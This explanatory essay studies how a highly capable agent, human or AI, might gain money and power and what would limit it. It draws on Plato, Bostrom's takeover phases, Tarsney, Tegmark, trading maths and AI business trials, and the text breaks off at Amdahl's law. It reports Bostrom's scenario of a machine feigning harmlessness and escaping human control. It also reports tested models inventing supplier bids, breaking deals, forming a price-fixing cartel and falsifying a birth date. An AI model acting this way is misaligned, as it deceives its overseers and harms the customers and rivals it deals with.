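# How a single agent with vast capabilities might gain wealth and power, and what would limit it

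## What the thought experiments ask

In these thought experiments, a single agent is far more capable than anyone around it. The questions are what that agent would do first, which resources it would need and what could stop it. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about goals, whether a person, a machine or a tightly coordinated group. Philosophers have told such stories since antiquity, mostly to ask about morality. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used them to ask how a machine, or its owners, might come to rule.

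One of the oldest thought experiments comes from Plato's *The Republic*, a dialogue on justice from the fourth century BC. Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, finds a gold ring on a corpse and discovers that turning its setting towards his palm makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to the court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon, who tells the story, uses it to argue that a just man with the same ring would behave no better.

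Whether Gyges's plan works depends on his capabilities, his starting position, the defences he faces and what counts as success. He can turn invisible, but the ring makes him no stronger or more persuasive. He already works for the king and has a legitimate way into the palace. The court relies on eyesight for protection, and the kingdom changes hands when the king dies. Success means taking one throne. Changing any of these conditions changes the outcome. In a republic, killing the chief magistrate would lead to an election rather than make Gyges ruler. If success meant ruling every kingdom on earth, invisibility would help with very little of the work, since a ruler has to give orders that people hear and obey.

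Glaucon seems to know that a ring would not be enough. When he describes the perfectly unjust man, who has no magic, he says the man must know the limits of his own powers and talk well enough to recover when a deed comes to light. "He who is found out is nobody," Glaucon adds. The man also needs force, money and friends. These requirements include most of what later writers put into their scenarios.

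### Three families of scenario

Gyges and the scientist in H. G. Wells's *The Invisible Man* (1897) both gain invisibility, though the scientist fares much worse. In stories like these, a person with an impossible gift is otherwise ordinary: he still sleeps, gets cold and can be in only one place. Such stories are therefore useful for seeing how much of a plan remains to be done even with the gift.

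In the second family the agent is a machine. The best-known treatment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about minds that greatly outperform humans in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom starts with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas because human brains have some capabilities that other brains lack. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Davis pointed out that much bigger increases in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Perhaps a supercomputer would be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. The objection means that a scenario has to explain how intelligence would lead to control, though it does not show that a superintelligence would be weak.

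In the third family of thought experiments, the agent is whoever owns such a machine. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with the Omega team, a secret group inside a company. Their AI earns them a fortune online, and they go on to build a media empire and gain political influence. Such a group acts as a single agent only as far as its members stay united. Bostrom notes that far fewer people may control a project than work on it. The owners therefore have to keep the loyalty of staff who could leave, talk to outsiders or take the machine for themselves, a problem that a lone shepherd does not have.

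### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most to a machine seeking control of the world, and calls them superpowers. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 summary of his chapter for an online reading group, an ability counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. The right-hand column below shows what meeting that condition would require.

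| Superpower | Use to the agent | What it must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | All other AI research, taken together |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Every general staff, ministry and boardroom |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, escaping human control | Every government, party, church and advertiser |
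| Hacking | Taking hardware, money and infrastructure | All security teams, software firms and intelligence agencies |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | The world's laboratories |
| Economic productivity | Money to spend on the rest | An economy of more than $100 trillion a year |

A rough calculation is possible for the last row. In a guest passage in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. If output scales with budget, that increase would bring the team's output to $10 trillion, which Christiano noted would still be a modest fraction of the world total. Matching a $100 trillion economy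 would take a 100,000-fold increase.

Another participant thought this bar too high, arguing that an agent does not need to outproduce everyone if it can overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano replied that stealing works only for an agent that is better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with taking other people's. He seems to be right about this, at least for an agent whose only superpower is economic, because wealth consists largely of claims that other people agree to honour.

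The condition also differs between abilities, because they combine in different ways. Two equal factories make twice as much as one, but strategic skill mostly doesn't add up like this. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat an internet crowd of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. An agent might therefore surpass everyone's combined strategic skill while producing only a tiny share of the world's output. But the rest of civilisation, which includes everyone else's machines, also improves. Grace noted that as long as most of a system's improvement comes from outside it, the outside world is probably improving about as fast.

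Much of the conclusion is thus already in the premise. Assuming that an agent can out-plan everyone else combined nearly settles who wins, but leaves open how anything would become that capable.

Bostrom describes four phases in which a machine might take power. In the first, before what he calls criticality, researchers build a seed AI, a system that can help improve its own design, though people still do most of the improving. In the second phase, the system becomes the main force behind its own improvement. Its intelligence rises explosively, and it acquires the superpowers it lacked. A machine good at AI research could, for instance, give itself social skills. In the third phase, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be harmless and escaping human control if it has to. In the last phase, it acts openly, perhaps killing the humans first to remove opposition.

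The third phase, pretence, is odd because it is useful only while somebody could still stop the machine. The scenario therefore contains a period in which the machine does not yet surpass everyone at everything that matters. Most of the interesting questions are about that period, which need not be short. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that the usual scenarios neglect the possibility that the machine will wait, though a machine with no natural lifespan loses little by waiting.

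### Decisive advantage and singleton

By the fourth phase, the machine needs a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals combined. Grace gives Bostrom's wording as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The size of the lead required depends on the world around the agent. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also says that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may also have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

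A holder who used the advantage fully would create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since a democratic world republic would qualify, as would a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had adopted. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

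An agent can be highly capable without having the advantage, and can have the advantage without forming a singleton. Copies of one AI might together outperform all of humanity but dominate nobody, because thousands of owners direct them to different ends. Grace calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. An agent with a lead may also decline to use it. Members of the reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have conquered the world with its first atomic bombs, given what the Soviet Union had already survived in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the country could have done it, no small group inside the country could easily have done so. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to use its lead to form a singleton. One reason is that a government would probably refuse an even gamble between ruling the world and being destroyed,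 while a machine less averse to risk might accept.

Bostrom also asks what capabilities a wise, patient singleton with no rivals would need to take over much of the accessible universe. He answers that present human intelligence would be enough, which shows how much of the difficulty comes from opponents.

### Why so many aims lead to money and power

Gyges wanted a throne, but the scenarios have a machine collecting money and influence whatever it might ultimately want. The usual explanation is that these are instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with other goals. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants a statue of himself in every town can both use ten million dollars. Survival is also an instrumental goal, since a dead agent can't pursue anything. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed several such goals and pointed out that they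 recur so widely that an observer who knew nothing about an agent's final goals could still predict some of its behaviour.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tested how far that prediction goes. He describes a position by the set of lotteries it makes available, a lottery being an assignment of probabilities to final outcomes. More power means a wider set. He then imagines an agent that maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted value of the outcomes, and draws its final goals at random, favouring no outcome in advance, ruling out no ranking and excluding only complete indifference. Given two positions, which will it choose? The answer depends on what "wider" means, and Tarsney works through four senses:

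- Inclusion: the stronger position offers every lottery that the weaker one does, and more. The random agent is likelier to choose it, but not certain to, because its favourite lottery may be available in both.
- Interiority: the stronger position extends the weaker one's options in every direction, so there is something to gain whatever the agent wants. The agent chooses it with probability 1.
- Permuted inclusion: the stronger position would include the weaker one's lotteries if some outcomes swapped labels. The agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, and sometimes no likelier.
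- Permuted interiority: after such a swap, the stronger position extends the weaker one's options in every direction. The agent is likelier to choose it, again without certainty.

The ring fits the first sense well, because it lets its owner do new things and he can still do everything he could before by leaving it unused. The throne does not fit, because a king loses the option of a quiet life. Money comes closest to interiority, though Tarsney warns that supposing a resource helps with every possible end takes quite a bit of idealisation.

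The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow had complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary. But they imply that any agent with real preferences will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is stronger in the sense of interiority, which matters for the scenarios.

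He proves that no single scale of power works for every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers A, because it can rule the disaster out there, whereas B leaves a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that only wants one prize prefers B, where its chance of the prize is 1/2 rather than 1/3. It is impossible to tell which position an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about what it wants.

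Real choices are mostly of this mixed kind, so the claim that agents seek power by default is often little help in predicting what they will do. Tarsney's one large exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In his model, it is at least as good as any other position for every agent, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. An agent with a fair chance of getting either will find it tempting unless its prospects are already excellent or it would have to give up a great deal to try. In a world of many strong parties, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power, the result may be of relatively little use in predicting what agents will do. The thought experiments usually stipulate an agent that does have a fair chance, and Tarsney did not show that their lesson also applies in a world of many strong parties.

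He leaves other gaps open. An agent might dislike seeking power. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone. In a group of friends so meek that each would accept anybody's choice of pizza, everyone has absolute power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict when they want different things and will not give way.

### The usual sequence and its limits

These ideas share a basic plan, with small variations. The agent first gets money, which buys most other things and attracts less attention than force. It then finds or makes helpers, because one body or one computer can do only so much. With money and helpers, it develops technology that nobody else has, and uses the lead to make itself secure against rivals. Bostrom's machine improves itself before any of this. Gyges doesn't need to get money first, because he already has the technology, his ring, and he needs only one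 helper, the queen. His security is doubtful, though, because Glaucon goes on to imagine a second ring, and Gyges would have good reason to worry about its owner.

Each stage has to work, and a plan of ten steps can be more likely to fail than succeed even if each step is likely to work. Such plans fail mainly for three reasons. The first is detection, the limit Glaucon named. Money moves through accounts, helpers talk, and once people notice the agent, it can no longer rely on their inattention. The second is resistance by those who notice and can act together, since an agent stronger than any one rival may still be weaker than all of them combined. The third is that the agent may destroy what it depends on while gaining power. A king lives off his shepherds' flocks, and a machine runs on electricity from power stations that, for now, people operate and repair.

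## Earning the first money

Most versions of the plan begin with money, and Max Tegmark's story of the Omega team gives the most figures for this stage. The team's AI, Prometheus, starts work on a Friday morning, and about three months later its owners have one of the largest media companies in the world. The version published in Nautilus, *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), includes enough numbers to check the arithmetic.

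### From piecework to a media company

Prometheus begins on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small, low-paid tasks such as transcribing recordings and labeling pictures. It can do about half of the kinds of task acceptably. The team rents cloud computers to run the task software, and each dollar of rent brings in more than two dollars of pay. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the team spends the proceeds on more computers, so the team's money doubles every eight hours and grows eightfold each day.

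Tegmark doesn't give a starting sum, but his other figures imply one of roughly $18,000, which a few well-paid researchers could put up between them. The team's money doubles three times a day, so a day's profit is seven times the sum the team had when the day began. Sunday's profit is $1 million, most of which is spent on Prometheus's first film, so the team must have had about $143,000 on Saturday night. It would have had an eighth of that a day earlier, when the piecework began around nightfall on Friday.

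Then the doubling stops. Prometheus is using up the supply of tasks, and the team finds that it can't earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention.

The team had already considered investing in the stock market next. It expected to beat other investors, but new rules on derivatives limited what it could do there, and selling its own products looked far more lucrative. Computer games seemed the best choice. *Skyrim*, a role-playing game, had grossed over $400 million in its first week in 2011, and the team thought Prometheus could make something as addictive in 24 hours with $1 million of computing. A game that brought in $250 million in a week would double the investment eight times in eight days, a return of about 3 percent an hour. That is slower than piecework but could earn much more in total, and with several new games a day the team expected to earn $10 billion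 before long.

A security specialist on the team talked the others out of games. Games need full access to the player's computer, and nobody on the team could tell what else a complicated program written by Prometheus might do once it was online. The same objection ruled out most other software. That left valuable digital products that people could watch or read without running Prometheus's code.

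The Omegas sell animated series, with the first episode free and later ones at 49 cents. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months. Earning $100 million a day requires selling about 200 million episodes. That is a large volume for a three-month-old company, but 40 million households buying five episodes each would be enough.

The media company grows much more slowly than the piecework did. Its earnings rise from $10 million to $100 million a day in two months, doubling about every 18 days rather than every eight hours. It still ends up earning a hundred times as much as the piecework did.

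### Market capacity

The ceiling on the piecework is an example of market capacity, the most an agent can earn from an opportunity before using it up. Ignoring it produces absurd forecasts. If $1,000 doubles every eight hours, it passes $1 billion after 20 doublings, in less than seven days. If market capacity limits earnings to $1 million a day, earning $1 billion takes at least 1,000 days.

In a simple model, the agent has capital K, earns a return r in each round, and can't earn more than C in a round however much it invests. Its profit per round is the smaller of r × K and C, so its money grows exponentially until K reaches C / r and linearly after that. For the Omegas, a round lasts eight hours, r is 100 percent and C is about $333,000. Starting from $1,000, they would reach the ceiling after 67 hours. An agent clever enough to double its money every four hours would get there about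 a day and a half sooner, but would then wait the same 1,000 days.

Beyond that point, the agent has no use for extra capital, and extra skill helps only if it raises the limit. The agent needs a bigger market, and moving to media provides one. At $100 million a day, making $1 billion takes ten days.

The limit on earnings also depends on competition. The Omegas have the only Prometheus. If a dozen firms had one, they would undercut each other until piecework paid little more than the cost of the computing. Competition matters for real AI systems too, because everyone who rents the same model can find the same business ideas.

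### Why a perfect forecaster cannot trade without limit

Financial markets are enormous, and an agent could trade in them without a product or customers. Even if it knew tomorrow's prices, its profits would be limited by price impact, which is the movement of a price against a trader caused by the trader's own orders. Buying pushes the price up, and selling pushes it down.

Large traders split an order into many small ones and spread them over hours or days. The average effect of the whole order follows what researchers call the square-root law:

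relative price move = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a daily price move), Q is the size of the order, V is the value traded in a day, and Y is a constant often taken to be about 1. According to *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011), the law held approximately across studies that measured impact differently and covered different assets and trading strategies. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) supported the square root with a complete survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

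One explanation for the square root is that buyers have already taken most of the offers to sell just above the current price, and the number of remaining offers rises roughly in proportion to the distance from that price. Pushing the price twice as far therefore takes about four times as much buying.

Now suppose the agent knows that a share is about to rise by a fraction e, its edge, and that it will be able to sell at the higher price. The first small purchases cost almost nothing extra and the last one bears the full impact. Under a square-root law the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final impact, so:

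profit = Q × (e − ⅔ × Y × σ × √(Q / V))

The agent should go on buying until its own orders have pushed the price up by the whole edge, since the next share would then cost as much as it is going to be worth. Setting Y × σ × √(Q / V) equal to e gives the best order size:

best Q = V × (e / (Y × σ))²

At the most profitable order size, the average cost is two-thirds of the edge, so the profit is a third of e × Q. If Y = 1, volatility is 2 percent, the edge is 1 percent and daily volume is $1 billion, the best order is $250 million, a quarter of the volume, and it earns about $0.8 million.

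| Order | Share of daily volume | Price move it causes | Profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.1% | 0.06% | $9,600 | 0.96% |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.20% | $87,000 | 0.87% |
| $100 million | 10% | 0.63% | $578,000 | 0.58% |
| $250 million | 25% | 1.00% | $833,000 | 0.33% |
| $500 million | 50% | 1.41% | $286,000 | 0.06% |
| $600 million | 60% | 1.55% | −$197,000 | −0.03% |

An agent that is right about the price still loses money if it buys $600 million of the share.

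Better forecasts do raise profits, since the profit at the best order size rises with the cube of the edge. Doubling the edge to 2 percent raises the profit to $6.7 million in theory, but the best order is then the whole day's volume. The edge also can't exceed the price movement, and this share typically moves 2 percent in a day, so even an agent that knew tomorrow's price exactly would have an edge of about 2 percent or less on most days.

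The main reason to doubt these numbers is the size of the order. *Co-impact* (2018) found that the square-root law holds relatively well for orders between about 0.1 and 10 percent of the volume, but $250 million is 25 percent. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the trader must also work neither too fast nor too slowly for the law to hold. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that a straight line fits small orders better, and that a logarithmic formula can fit the whole range better than the square root.

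The value of Y is also a round number. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimated it for Apple shares at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. The estimate covers only one share and comes from one independent researcher, who had to reconstruct the large orders from anonymous trading records. If the true figure is 0.34, the formula gives a best order of more than twice the daily volume, which is meaningless. The best order size is therefore uncertain, but an order of $100 million, at the edge of the tested range, earns between about $0.6 million and $0.9 million whichever of these values is right.

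Hiding its identity would not help the agent much either. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) shuffled the identities of traders in Tokyo trading data and built artificial large orders from the relabelled trades. These had the same impact on prices as real large orders, which suggests that prices respond to the flow of orders, not to who places them.

An agent can still trade many shares at once. If it had a separate 1 percent edge every day on each of a hundred shares like this one, it would make about $83 million a day, not far short of the Omegas' media income. It would need $25 billion to do this, and it would have to keep finding the edges while other traders looked for the same ones. An agent that started with $1,000 and earned 1 percent a day would take 70 trading days to double its money and five and a half years to reach $1 billion, even if its trades never moved prices. Trading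 is therefore too slow for a poor agent and earns too little for a rich one unless the agent can borrow heavily, which may be why Tegmark has regulators restrict derivatives first.

The closest real case is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades on statistical patterns. *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, puts the fund's average return at 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, $10 billion earns $6.6 billion in a year, and would grow to $1.6 trillion in ten years if the firm could reinvest everything. Instead, the firm has kept the fund to around $10 billion and pays out the profits, mostly to its own staff. This is good evidence that even the most successful traders known are limited more by how much money their strategies can handle than by a lack of ideas. If an agent got past that limit,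 exchanges or governments might close the market to it.

The AI systems of 2025 showed no visible advantage in trading. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 ran that autumn, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. Two made a profit and four lost 30 percent or more. Luck could explain their ranking, because the contest was short and the models traded with borrowed money as well. Newer models have since replaced all six.

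### Owning property without being a person

This section has so far assumed that the agent can keep what it earns. That is easy for a human, who has legal personality, meaning the capacity to own things, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. The Omegas also have it, both as individuals and through their companies, but a machine acting for itself does not.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes legal obstacles to an AI agent earning money on its own. Financial rules require transactions to be traceable to identifiable people, and Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, requires a corporation's directors to be human. The paper proposes a new legal form, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and which could hold property and make contracts in its own name. Each act would need a digital certificate to be valid. Humans would own the A-corp, so the AI would control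 the wealth without owning it. Arbel and colleagues support the idea partly because an AI that controls assets has something to lose if a court orders damages.

Until something like that exists, the machine needs a proxy: a person or organisation that acts for it, knowingly or not. The proxy opens the account, passes the identity check and signs. The money then legally belongs to the proxy, and if the proxy decides to keep it, the machine can't go to court. Cryptocurrency partly avoids this problem, because whoever has the key controls the coins, but a landlord or an electricity company still wants a customer it can sue.

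Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, has run into these obstacles. In 2026 it put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a shop, Andon Market. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and supplied $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna interviewed job applicants, but bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report that draws on Bloomberg, notes that the staff are legally employees of Andon Labs.

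The company's café in Stockholm had more trouble because many suppliers there asked for BankID, the Swedish digital identity, which the café's AI manager, Mona, could not get. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reported that Mona ended up with a three-year fixed-price electricity contract when it might have found a cheaper supplier. The café still opened, but Mona's lack of legal personality narrowed the choice of suppliers and raised the bills.

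### How AI agents have done in business

Once an agent has a proxy, it can try to make money. The best-known attempt by a current system began in 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge as a shop for about a month under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

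Claudius lost money, mostly through bad commercial judgement. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold cola for $3 next to a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free. It priced metal cubes below cost and gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When someone pointed out the problem with the discount, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

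The second phase used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including software that showed what each item had cost. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. The most useful change was that the researchers made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. They also added an AI chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80 percent but approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

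The business still depended on people. Claudius could not pay suppliers and had to go through a human for every purchase. Staff also had to stop it from signing an onion futures contract, which a 1958 American law forbids, and from offering a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where reporters were trying to trick it, started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation, wine and a live fish. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes the outcome as financial ruin.

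Models do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, deal with late deliveries and refunds, and pay a $2 daily fee. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

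Turning $500 into $15,515 in a year means doubling the money about five times, or once every 74 days. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times as much. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that pace models would need nearly five more years to close the gap, though they may well do it sooner. Even then they would earn only about $170 a day, because one vending machine has a limited number of customers.

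Some of the money in these simulations comes from conduct that real customers and suppliers might punish, but the simulated year ends before lawsuits or a bad reputation can hurt the agent. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that called for refunds as it built up its balance. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, organised a price-fixing cartel in a version of the test where several models compete at one location.

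After four months of running Andon Market, the AI agent Luna was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent at $7,500 a month explains at most half of that. Luna had estimated early on that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close, and answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries".

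A shop in an expensive district is a hard way for an agent to earn its first money, so the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, is more informative. In it, the models choose their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help allowed. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The models could not send unsolicited sales messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

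| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 before the cost of running the models. Astra came first by doing very little, spending about $65 per business on advertising and turning away paying customers because it applied the delivery rule too strictly. Fable was the only model that sold steadily, mainly permit reports for builders and printed funeral programmes, and it took in $698.

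Fable may have been closer to breaking even than the table suggests. All the sales came through Google ads, and 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, with the same number of clicks and the same average sale, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640, or roughly $940 higher. That would have covered nearly all of its $1,013 loss if filling the extra orders cost nothing. Seventy-seven hours is also very little time for a new business to find customers, and most human founders would have lost money too.

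The bank accounts that Andon Labs supplied didn't solve the identity problem either. According to Faisal, Astra would not agree to websites' terms for its businesses and asked people for help 21 times. Fable declined to enter a false date of birth on sign-up forms, and Neon twice made one up.

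## Running many copies at high speed

A person with superhuman powers can still do only one thing at a time, in one place. Shamus Young (2008), in *With Great Power…*, asked what good he could do if he could throw a tank, fly as fast as a fighter jet and survive almost any weapon, but saw, heard and knew no more than anyone else, and he couldn't think of much. In Darfur, a region of Sudan then at war, he would have to rely on someone else to tell him who was fighting whom, and that person might mislead him. Even with an honest guide, he could protect only one group of people in an area of 493,180 square kilometres. He would have no way to find drug shipments that professional investigators miss, and he would hear about most crimes after they were over. His best idea was to serve as an air ambulance, and he guessed that he might save a couple of lives a year.

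That guess seems low for someone who could fly patients to hospital all day. But even if he saved ten people a day, that would be 3,650 a year, while about 60 million people die each year.

The Omegas ran out of piecework, and the hero's earnings would be similarly limited by the number of days he could work. One of Young's readers suggested that the hero hire himself out through a state government for $50,000 a day, three days a week. That comes to $7.8 million a year, so he would need 128 years to earn $1 billion.

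A trained AI system is essentially a large file of numbers, so loading the file onto a second set of chips produces a second worker with all the skills of the first. The number of workers then depends on how many chips and how much electricity the agent or its owner can get.

### Karnofsky's calculation

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity by outnumbering it. His essay, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, relies on the fact that training a system takes far more computing than running it. Whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies:

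copies running for a year = training operations ÷ (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing power human-level AI might need. He supposed that such a system would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ operations, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

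This was a forecast about 2036. By 2025, outside analysts had estimated that the largest training runs used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the same 10¹⁴ operations a second per copy, that much computing would run about 160,000 copies for a year, far fewer than in the forecast.

| Training run | 10¹³ operations a second per copy | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 1.6 million copies | 160,000 | 16,000 |
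| 10³⁰ operations | 3.2 billion copies | 320 million | 32 million |

Nobody knows how much computing power a digital worker with human-level skills would need, so nobody knows which column is right. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Language models may need less, because they do about two operations per parameter for each word fragment they write. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 fragments a second needs about 10¹³ operations per second.

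The copies could also run for all 8,766 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so 160,000 copies would work as many hours as about 700,000 people. If the training took 100 days, the same machines could also run about 580,000 copies at once for as long as somebody paid for them. That is comparable to the workforce of a very large company or a small country. It would matter a great deal in one industry, but it would still be smaller than the human population.

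Karnofsky expects the first copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so that the population of copies could grow into the billions. Limited demand would slow this growth, since a million copies offering the same service would lower its price.

A developer might also have spent nearly everything on training. With only 1 percent of its budget left, it could run only about a hundredth as many copies. Karnofsky argues that investors would put up at least as much again once the system had proved itself. They probably would, but the money would go to the company, and a machine acting for itself would have to find its own money to rent computers.

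### What copies cost and what they do

An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of what the computing for many copies would cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings in a forum. In 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, they closed 97 percent of a performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of it in a week.

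If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents used ten times as many hours to get about four times the result. Each agent-hour therefore achieved less than a human hour, although the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close. The agents' advantage was that nine could work at once, day and night.

The computing cost was $22.50 per agent-hour. At that price, one agent running continuously would cost about $197,000 a year, and 160,000 of them would cost about $32 billion. GPT-6 Astra's simulated vending profit of about $15,000 would pay for one such agent for four weeks. Simpler work would need less computing, and prices may fall quickly, but an agent that has just earned its first money can't afford to run copies on that scale.

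AI companies can afford much more. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own use of agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, about a fifth of the 160,000 copies in the calculation. The comparison is loose, since the figure covers only one platform and an agent waiting for a program to finish uses little computing.

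Those 30,000 agents were not equivalent to 30,000 independent researchers. Mint reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development and was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that, by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At eight hours per workday, this is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent working around the clock for each researcher on duty. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions that the figure measures running time, not the equivalent of three extra researchers. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

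### Speed and Amdahl's law

An agent can also run each copy faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. For every second the captors experience, the prisoner experiences more than 11 days. If they take five minutes to discuss something, the prisoner has nine and a half years to prepare for their decision.

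But anything that requires the captors' cooperation still happens at their pace. If a captor takes ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner waits nearly four months.

Speed does not improve the quality of thought. Vinge calls a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity" and compares it to a dog's mind running at very high speed. At a million times normal speed, a dog would live through a thousand years in under nine hours, but Vinge doubts that those years would produce any human insight.

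Current systems are nowhere near a million times faster than people at this kind of work. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If all of these came from the 30,000 agents on its main platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, shows how much a faster mind speeds up a whole project. If a share p of the work can run s times faster and the rest can't speed up at all, then:

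overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

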